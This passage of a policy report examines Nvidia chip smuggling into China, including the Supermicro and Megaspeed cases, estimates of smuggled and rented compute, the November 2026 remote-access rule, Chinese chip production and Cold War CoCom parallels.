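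Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The money came through intermediaries in several Asian countries. For the second order, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 2,400 chips priced at $55.6 million. The deposit was less than 3% of the price, so the buyer had little at risk.

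The scheme failed because of a seizure and a tip. In February BIS agents stopped the first part of the second order in Atlanta. Prosecutors say the group then used warehouses near New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and prepared the chips for export as "adapters". In May someone told BIS about pallets in a New Jersey warehouse, and agents removed them. The smugglers thought the chips had been stolen, and they paid a $1 million ransom into an account the US government controlled. Neither The Wire China nor the Justice Department says a bank noticed the earlier transfers.

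Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, so the charges over the relabelling and the attempt to recover the chips remain allegations against them. Epoch AI, citing Hsu's plea agreement, reports that 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China. That is only about a quarter of the planned total, but 1,776 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 16 days.

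Smaller cases show similar warning signs. Janford Realtor, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, received nearly $4 million from China and used fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand, according to the indictment summarised by Morrison Foerster. Prosecutors say it got 400 older A100 chips to China before agents blocked two further shipments (Fortune, 2026). ALX Solutions, a California company, opened 20 days after the 2022 controls began. It received its money from companies in China and Hong Kong that were not listed as recipients of the goods.

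### Supermicro's dummy servers

A much larger case involves insiders at Supermicro, the American server builder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes charges against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. The three allegedly had a South-East Asian company order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pretend to be the end user. A logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, more than the 10,000-chip purchase would cost.

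Supermicro's compliance team and the US Commerce Department inspected the buyer's stock. Prosecutors say the group set out thousands of non-working copies of the servers for these visits. Security cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four charges, including obstruction of justice, in October 2026 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial is due to begin in March 2027.

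Prosecutors announced a wider indictment on 8 December 2026 in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The indictment adds the owner of a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026). It also links the case to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials had been investigating separately.

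### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its new Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. It bought most of them from the American branch of a Chinese company already under US sanctions for supplying China's military. By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion.

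Much of Megaspeed's business, renting chips in South-East Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, was generally legal. Alibaba also reportedly lent the company money, with its Malaysian business as collateral, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling mainly because many of its chips could not be found. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, with about 50,000 missing. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and nobody has proved the allegation in court.

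The disputed quantity is large, given Grunewald's estimate that only about 40,000 H200s have legally entered mainland China. Finding the missing servers in a warehouse wouldn't fully prove that they are real, since the dummies in the Supermicro case were in a warehouse too. Storage would also be somewhat suspicious because a cloud company earns nothing from stored servers, although new ones sometimes wait for space or power.

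### Chips at blacklisted universities

Chinese public records show some of the chips' final users. Kondi found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with suppliers that had no credentials to sell them. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported that universities on American blacklists had obtained chips.

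Fifty-six H100s would need about 17 months to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the purchases matter little for training frontier models. They matter more for military research, which can often use small clusters. Nvidia told The Wire China that China has more than enough domestic chips for military use, which may be true, but these institutions evidently still wanted Nvidia's. Six months of published contracts can reveal only a small part of the trade, because buyers can leave the chips out of the contract description.

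### How many chips have reached China

In an early estimate for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). They extrapolated from the number of Chinese dealers and the amount each one sold. They estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 30% of the computing capacity China added that year for running finished models, with a median of 6%.

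Epoch AI built on this method in April 2026 and estimated the total in two ways. For the first, it added up the alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this figure for false claims and failed shipments, and increased it for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment is mostly guesswork, since Epoch AI assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the total. Before any reduction for false claims, an 80% detection rate would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents, and a 10% rate about 2.8 million.

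For its second approach, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. It assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining them gave 660,000.

The table compares Epoch AI's results with earlier ones. The 2025 estimate in the middle column comes from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

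| H100-equivalents smuggled into China | Earlier estimates, with 90% range | Epoch AI, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The estimates broadly agree, but they share methods and much of the same reporting, so they aren't independent. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the diversions on Epoch AI's list, so a different outcome in either case could change the result considerably. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

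Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025, with a range from about a fifth to more than half. ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips would be just under a quarter of that total, using Epoch's median. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

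SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Nanos and his co-authors, gives a newer and higher figure. It says restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 13 megawatts per 10,000 chips, that would be about 1.15 million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer. The figure covers a later period than Epoch AI's estimate, so the two may be compatible. SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data behind the figure, so outsiders can't easily check it.

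### The gap over Chinese subsidiaries

A Chinese company may not need to smuggle chips if its foreign subsidiary can buy them openly. The licence requirement for foreign companies with a parent headquartered in China dates from November 2023.

Crowell & Moring explains that the AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its worldwide licensing system. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether they still needed a licence under the older requirement, for example to sell chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

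BIS took more than a year to clarify, in its guidance of 31 May 2026, that companies had needed licences all along. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that genuine data-centre operators may continue to use and service their existing chips until further notice. The guidance therefore affects new purchases much more than chips that subsidiaries already have.

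The confusion also weakened any case against banks under General Prohibition 10, because during that year a bank could plausibly have believed that a sale to a subsidiary was legal. The 2026 guidance removes that excuse, but the rule still depends on finding the ultimate parent. Megaspeed had separated from its Chinese parent and had a Singapore address, so a seller that checked only the registered headquarters would have seen no problem. Kondi, however, describes a web of owners who may have ties to China.

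### Nvidia's denial and Huang's testimony

Nvidia long disputed that there was a problem. In 2025, Tom's Hardware quoted the company as saying "there is no evidence of chip diversion", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly said the same that May. By then Hsu had been exporting chips for about seven months and, if the indictment is correct, the Supermicro group had just sent $510 million worth of servers to China.

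Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his position on chip smuggling before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). This was his first such acknowledgement, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Scott opened with concerns about "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds", and Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having repeatedly lied to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

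Huang said Nvidia had complied with the rules and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). That explanation is fair for Operation Gatekeeper, where Lenovo made the sale, but less convincing for Megaspeed, which was an approved Nvidia cloud partner and bought some of its chips directly from Nvidia. Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence.

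Nvidia has also argued that building a data centre from smuggled parts makes no sense, partly because the company won't repair them. The size of the Chinese market for such parts suggests that many buyers disagree. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

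### Checking customers

Lenovo and Supermicro both employed staff to check buyers. Hsu gave Lenovo false information, and at Supermicro a co-founder was among those accused of deceiving the compliance team. More questionnaires would probably not have stopped either scheme.

Facts that the buyer doesn't control would have been more useful. Relying on press reports, Grunewald identifies Supermicro's South-East Asian customer as OBON of Bangkok. Its $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, while the total capacity of Thailand's data centres is only a few hundred megawatts. Anyone who asked the local power company could have found the problem. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) recommends that chip producers verify for themselves that products reach only authorised buyers.

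A seller that checks its buyers loses a sale each time it catches a smuggler. Sellers are likely to check more carefully when they have more to fear from selling to a smuggler than from losing a sale. After the US tightened its rules for South-East Asia in November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four countries there. Such a halt prevents smuggling by customers in those countries, but it also denies servers to the honest ones.

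Outsiders also need a reason to report what they see. The source of the tip in Operation Gatekeeper seems to have received no reward, and Grunewald supports a bill in Congress that would reward people who report export violations. Offering a share of a large fine might seriously threaten a scheme with 20 or 30 people in its group chat, since any of them could report it.

### Inspecting servers and locating chips

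The Supermicro case shows that inspectors need to switch servers on rather than rely on serial numbers. Each H100 holds a unique secret cryptographic key, so it can produce a signature that a plastic copy or another chip can't. An inspector with a laptop could in principle check a large sample this way in a day.

BIS would still need staff to make the visits. The Wire China reports that the agency has steadily lost staff since early 2025, although Congress has since raised its budget by 23%, according to Morrison Foerster. Foreign governments could help. Washington asked Malaysia in 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia planned tighter rules. In February 2025, Singapore police arrested three men over servers that later went to Malaysia, according to Pacific Forum.

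Location verification would let inspectors do part of their job remotely. A trusted computer in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 17 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. A chip in a Malaysian data centre just across the border can answer in a few milliseconds. If a chip that should be in that data centre never answers in less than 17 milliseconds, an inspector should visit to check whether it is there.

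The method can't show exactly where a chip is, and a slow network can make a chip that is where it should be look distant. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. But if the rules required chips to respond regularly, the seller would learn within days that 1,000 servers had stopped responding and could refuse the next order. Nvidia announced software for locating chips in December 2025, but customers could choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably wouldn't.

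Detecting missing chips mostly limits repeat purchases by a determined state. A government that has received its 10,000 chips may not care that Nvidia knows they are missing. Chips that stopped working without a recent location check would be a stronger barrier, but every customer would then depend on Nvidia, and indirectly on Washington, to keep its data centre running. Many customers would object, and the change would not affect the millions of chips already sold.

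### Following the money

Payments left clear traces in the smaller cases. Hao Global's deposit fits a pattern that banks looking for money laundering know well, in which a company with no real business passes money on almost as soon as it arrives.

No single company saw the whole transaction. Hao Global's bank could see that the money came from Hong Kong, but probably did not know that Hsu had promised the chips to a customer in Thailand. Lenovo knew about the supposed Thai customer but not where Hsu got the money. Each fact looks harmless on its own. A rule that made large chip buyers show the seller who was funding the purchase would give the seller both facts. It would add little work for an honest buyer, since a lender would ask for the same information.

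Smugglers would adapt by routing the money through a company in the same country as the false end user. They would need another front company and another bank account, which would give investigators another chance to find them. The measure would not have stopped Hsu's first order if he had also found an American company willing to pose as its funder.

Tracing payments is less useful against a company like Megaspeed, because a real cloud business has legitimate reasons to receive money from China. Alibaba's loan and rental payments would look much the same to a bank whether the servers stayed in Malaysia or were moved to Shenzhen.

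## Renting computing power abroad and making chips at home

A Chinese developer can use American chips without needing a smuggler to bring them into China. An engineer in Beijing can send a training program and data to a Malaysian data centre over the internet, then download the finished model, which fits on a hard disk. China can also make its own chips, in which case the developer doesn't need a foreign seller either.

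### Chinese models in foreign data centres

Usually a local cloud company buys Nvidia chips, installs them in a data centre and charges a Chinese customer to use them. Chinese firms dominate this rental market in South-East Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. Noah Tan describes several deals in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train AI for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip, for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Together these chips have the computing power of about 34,000 H100s.

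Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported that Alibaba also used an intermediary, Speedmatrix, to run Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026).

Noah Tan points out that INF Tech rented enough chips to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Those chips could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about six days.

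Nobody has published a reliable total for rented compute, but the estimates in the last section allow a rough guess. Subtracting Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips from Grunewald's "almost half" of China's compute leaves around 600,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates come from different studies, so the true number could easily be half or twice that.

There is room for much more. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, enough to power some 2.3 million H100s. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. Not all of that capacity is for AI or for Chinese customers.

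### Why renting was legal

US export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical information. BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was none of these. A data centre could therefore rent chips to a customer who could not legally have imported them, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could even rent chips inside the United States, although Noah Tan suspects most preferred other countries, where American agencies have less power to watch them.

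BIS could have made foreign data centres promise not to serve Chinese customers as a condition of their chip licences, but it did not. Noah Tan lists several possible reasons: American companies kept their market share, intelligence agencies may have learned something about Chinese AI from cloud providers, and Washington kept in reserve a threat it could use only once. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) similarly argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government had chosen.

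The government changed its mind after July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American systems. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips and of using such chips remotely through a party in Thailand. Only obtaining the chips would have been illegal. In *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that BIS's enforcement staff then began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. Stanciuc also reported doubts about whether BIS had authority over cloud contracts.

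### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS dealt with those doubts by continuing to regulate chips rather than rental contracts. Its new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

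AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises the rule as treating remote access as an export. That is close to its practical effect, but Wiley notes that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without fully abandoning it. The legally relevant event is a change in how someone uses the chip. Morrison Foerster explains that if a Thai data centre bought its chips for local customers and later offers them to a Chinese company, that change can require a licence even if the present owner took no part in the original sale. BIS can therefore regulate companies that rent out chips but have never imported anything.

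Compute is "significant" above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. BIS counts the chips in a data centre together with those in any "linked data centres", sites networked to share work and data as one system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a large cluster between two buildings. It also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts.

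Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". BIS can't remove chips from a data centre in Johor, so its main threat is to stop the operator from buying more. That threat is serious for a growing cloud company, but less so for an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

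The rule's other licence requirement, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, applies even if no Chinese company will use them. The exemption for companies with an American parent depends on monthly reports (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). BIS also threatens import restrictions and further limits on chips for countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to police their own data centres. Within a week, Malaysia was preparing advice for operators. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

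The rule still allows some renting. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. That exemption could be hard to police, because a social media company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model. Noah Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means to.

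### How many chips the threshold allows

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of about 15,800. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, but the chip reaches them only by skipping zeros in the data, which the official measure excludes. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or about 330 B200s, which score about 36,000 each. INF Tech's cluster was about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's was 45 times the threshold.

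A cluster of 760 H100s fills 95 servers and uses about one megawatt. Colossus 2 has about 2,000 times as much compute, so the threshold is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model in a single foreign data centre.

The rule's threshold is too high to enforce a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster just below the threshold could perform that many operations in about 38 days, so it could complete nine such runs in a year. To enforce the cap through this rule, governments would have to set a much lower threshold or require data centres to report how long each customer uses the chips.

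Tenants may also hide by using a shell company to conceal their owner, disguising their location online, or spreading their work among several providers, as Noah Tan warns. Splitting one training run among small clusters in many data centres is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results, and connecting the sites may make them "linked" under the rule. Running a finished model is easier to divide because each copy needs only a few servers and doesn't need to communicate with the others. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and serve many users. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

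Chinese companies can also use data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. No chip leaves the country, so BIS has no export to license. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by extending export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. If enacted, the bill would still leave BIS to write the restrictions.

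### Rent as a recurring payment

Renting a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, down 7% in under a month, according to a price index in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, renting the computing power of 10,000 H100s costs about $23 million a month. Buying the chips would cost a state $310 million once, and they would work for years.

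A tenant renting computing power abroad has to pay every month, and the owner has to keep the machines running. If a bank freezes a payment, the owner has a commercial reason to cut off the tenant. The government of the country where the data centre is located can also order the owner to do so. Paying in advance protects the tenant from a frozen transfer but not from such an order. Much of the Chinese demand in South-East Asia is under contracts of five to seven years, so the authorities have plenty of time to identify the tenant.

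The new rule also gives banks more reason to be cautious about handling payments for rented computing power. Previously, if the chips had been exported legally, a bank that handled the rent had no export violation to worry about. If the data centre now needs a licence and doesn't have one, General Prohibition 10 should apply to a bank that knows this and continues to finance or service the chips.

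But blocking rental payments can't undo a finished training run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 300,000 B300-hours, which would cost around $2.2 million. That is less than a tenth of the price of a thousand H100s, and small enough to pass for an ordinary company's cloud bill. A 10,000-chip cluster could finish the run in three days, while banks took months to report some of the Iranian payments described earlier. Losing access would do much more damage to a developer that needs rented chips for a whole year, to train a series of models or serve its users.

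### What Chinese developers stand to lose

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its next flagship model in November 2026. The new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

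The chip rule is not the only cause of these delays. Z.AI was behind schedule partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) also points to several causes and says Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. At the current growth rate, the leaders' training compute more than triples in nine months.

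Moonshot's forecast also depends on a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened. Some data centres will get licences, and others may ignore the deadline. The company has an interest in how Washington and Beijing see the rule, though it isn't clear whether exaggerating the damage would help it.

SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled by early December. Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told buyers in the region that they can't deliver servers already on order, and some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A sanctioned state's front company would look for operators in a hurry to sell, though it would now need a licence even for a second-hand server in Malaysia.

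### How many chips China makes

The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated in March that China could buy up to one million H200-class chips under the January terms of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Those chips would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so Chinese production would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the chips smuggled into China in 2025, and a sixth of the computing power of Colossus 2.

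Chip counts make China's industry look larger. Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, or 41% of the Chinese market, according to IDC figures reported by Reuters. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, about 116,000. But these totals ignore differences in performance, and they include chips that China designed but did not make. Front companies had tricked TSMC into making more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to a 2025 CSIS estimate. Some of the apparent growth in Chinese production therefore came from Taiwan, and Huawei can't easily repeat that purchase.

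Huawei's Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, combines two such dies and is about 80% as fast as an H100 on 16-bit calculations. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and is faster than Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the same period, but uses about four times as much electricity. China can accept this more easily than most countries because it has plenty of electricity.

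Huawei's individual chips are years behind Nvidia's. Its 2025 roadmap schedules the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, with about the same 8-bit speed that Nvidia's H100 reached in 2022.

Software and reliability have also caused problems. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, repeatedly failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia for training. However, Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips and 13.2 trillion tokens of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 10²⁵ FLOP. So by April 2025 a Chinese company had already used about ten times the proposed cap on chips of its own design, though TSMC may have made some of them.

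### Lithography and memory

A chip factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer with light, and finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's and Cambricon's most advanced chips, uses older machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. SMIC prints a fine layer by exposing the wafer several times with slightly different patterns. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, which ruins chips.

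The effect appears in the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. In early 2025 the Financial Times put the yield for the Ascend 910C at about 40%, double that of a year earlier. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that only about 20% of Cambricon's most advanced chips worked, although the company planned to make 500,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2026. At a 20% yield, a factory needs three times as many wafers as at 60% to produce the same number of working chips.

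China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming to reach that goal in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

High-bandwidth memory may limit China's computing power more than processor production does. The United States banned sales of this memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had bought large stocks from South Korea. As those stocks run out, Huawei needs a domestic supplier. It has announced its own memory for newer Ascend chips, but according to Counterpoint Research, no Chinese company had a measurable share of the world market as of mid-2026. China's usable compute therefore might not double even if SMIC doubled its output of processors.

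The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to check without knowing the production figure it starts from. A hundred times the Institute for Progress's figure for all of China would be 25 million H100-equivalents a year, more than all the world's chipmakers combined had sold by the end of 2025. The claim therefore assumes enormous growth at Nvidia too, but China is certainly far behind.

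### Did export controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics say the controls created the competitor that Washington fears. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Before the controls, a Chinese developer had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software when it could buy a better chip from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei and Cambricon customers and revenue, and gave engineers at Chinese AI companies a reason to fix the software. China also put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into a new state chip fund in 2024, more than it put into either earlier fund.

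Defenders reply that China had wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. The first of those funds dates from 2014, and the "Made in China 2025" plan set ambitious targets for self-sufficiency in 2015. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the broad controls on AI chips. Nvidia's lost market share is also weak evidence that China makes more chips than it otherwise would have, because a ban on Nvidia's products raises its competitors' share even if they make no more chips than before.

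Noah Tan describes Beijing's reaction to the H200 as lukewarm, and notes that the government has pushed technology companies towards domestic chips. This is consistent with both accounts. Beijing may have learned from the controls not to depend on American suppliers, or it may always have intended to replace them once it could.

The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips while limiting the industry's ability to make them. SMIC is short of good lithography machines and Huawei is short of memory, so extra orders can't produce many extra chips in the same year. But those orders help pay for research and new factories, so any acceleration in Chinese chipmaking should appear later.

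For now, China has less compute than it would have without the controls, even if critics are right that the controls spurred domestic chip production. If China would have made no AI chips without them, the controls would have added 250,000 H100-equivalents of production in 2026 but kept China from importing far more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. But a domestic industry is permanent, and once it is large enough, neither New York banks nor American export officials can cut off its customers.

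### CoCom and the Soviet computer industry

During the Cold War, Western governments tried to restrict the Soviet bloc's access to computers. In 1949 the United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and most of NATO. CoCom had no treaty or enforcement agency. Its members agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, and each government licensed its own exporters. Like today's chip controls, CoCom's rules for computers set limits on processing speed, and it had to raise them repeatedly as ordinary office machines became faster.

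The Soviet Union responded by copying American computers. In the late 1960s it decided to base a new family of computers on IBM's System/360, which had gone on sale in the middle of the decade. This let Soviet engineers use IBM's software instead of writing their own. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation. Soviet factories later copied American minicomputers and Intel processors with similar delays.

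The Soviet Union copied chip designs but could not manufacture them well because its factories lacked pure materials and precise equipment. Many of the chips they produced failed. The KGB also ran a large programme to steal Western technology, which a Soviet officer revealed to French intelligence in 1981. Even so, Western estimates in the 1980s typically put Soviet computers around a decade behind Western ones, with the largest gap in the most powerful machines.

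The best-known breach of the embargo took place between 1982 and 1984, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler model. A former employee of a trading company involved in the sale reported it to CoCom in December 1985, too late to stop the delivery. American officials said the machines had helped make Soviet submarines much quieter. Others doubted this, because some submarines had become quieter before the machines arrived. Congress still punished both companies with trade restrictions in 1988.

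Recent chip-smuggling cases also involve false descriptions and tips from insiders. But the Toshiba machines could do more lasting damage than a smuggled AI chip because they could make many propellers. A lithography machine can likewise print millions of chips over its lifetime. ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, mostly from legal sales of older machines. Preventing ASML from servicing those machines might therefore reduce China's future compute more than stopping another shipment of servers would.

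CoCom's export controls were only part of the reason the Soviet Union lagged in computing. Soviet planners rewarded factories for meeting output targets rather than for making reliable products, and customers could rarely choose another supplier. China has competing companies, many engineers trained abroad and far more trade with the countries that restrict it, so it is less likely to stay as far behind. The Soviet Union also built thousands of nuclear missiles despite its inferior computers.

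### States without a chip industry

Russia, Iran and North Korea can't follow China's example soon. Russia designed its own Elbrus and Baikal processors, but TSMC made the advanced versions until 2022. In 2024 Russia announced its first domestic lithography machine, which prints features of 350 nanometres, a size leading chipmakers reached in the mid-1990s. TSMC made the H100 with a process about ten generations newer.

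Money alone would not close that gap. A modern chip factory costs more than $20 billion and needs equipment from a few suppliers in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which won't sell to a state under embargo. The state would also have to find thousands of experienced engineers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. China has worked on these problems for decades, with a large electronics industry and customers who will buy imperfect chips.

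A state without such an industry has to buy or rent its compute from someone else. That makes it more vulnerable to a payment cut-off than China, unless China becomes its supplier. Noah Tan reports that Chinese companies currently face a severe shortage of AI chips for export. The shortage matters for a state that wants hundreds of thousands of chips, but less for one that wants a thousand, because China makes the equivalent of a thousand H100s in about a day and a half.

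## Cutting off Chinese banks: other payment systems and retaliation

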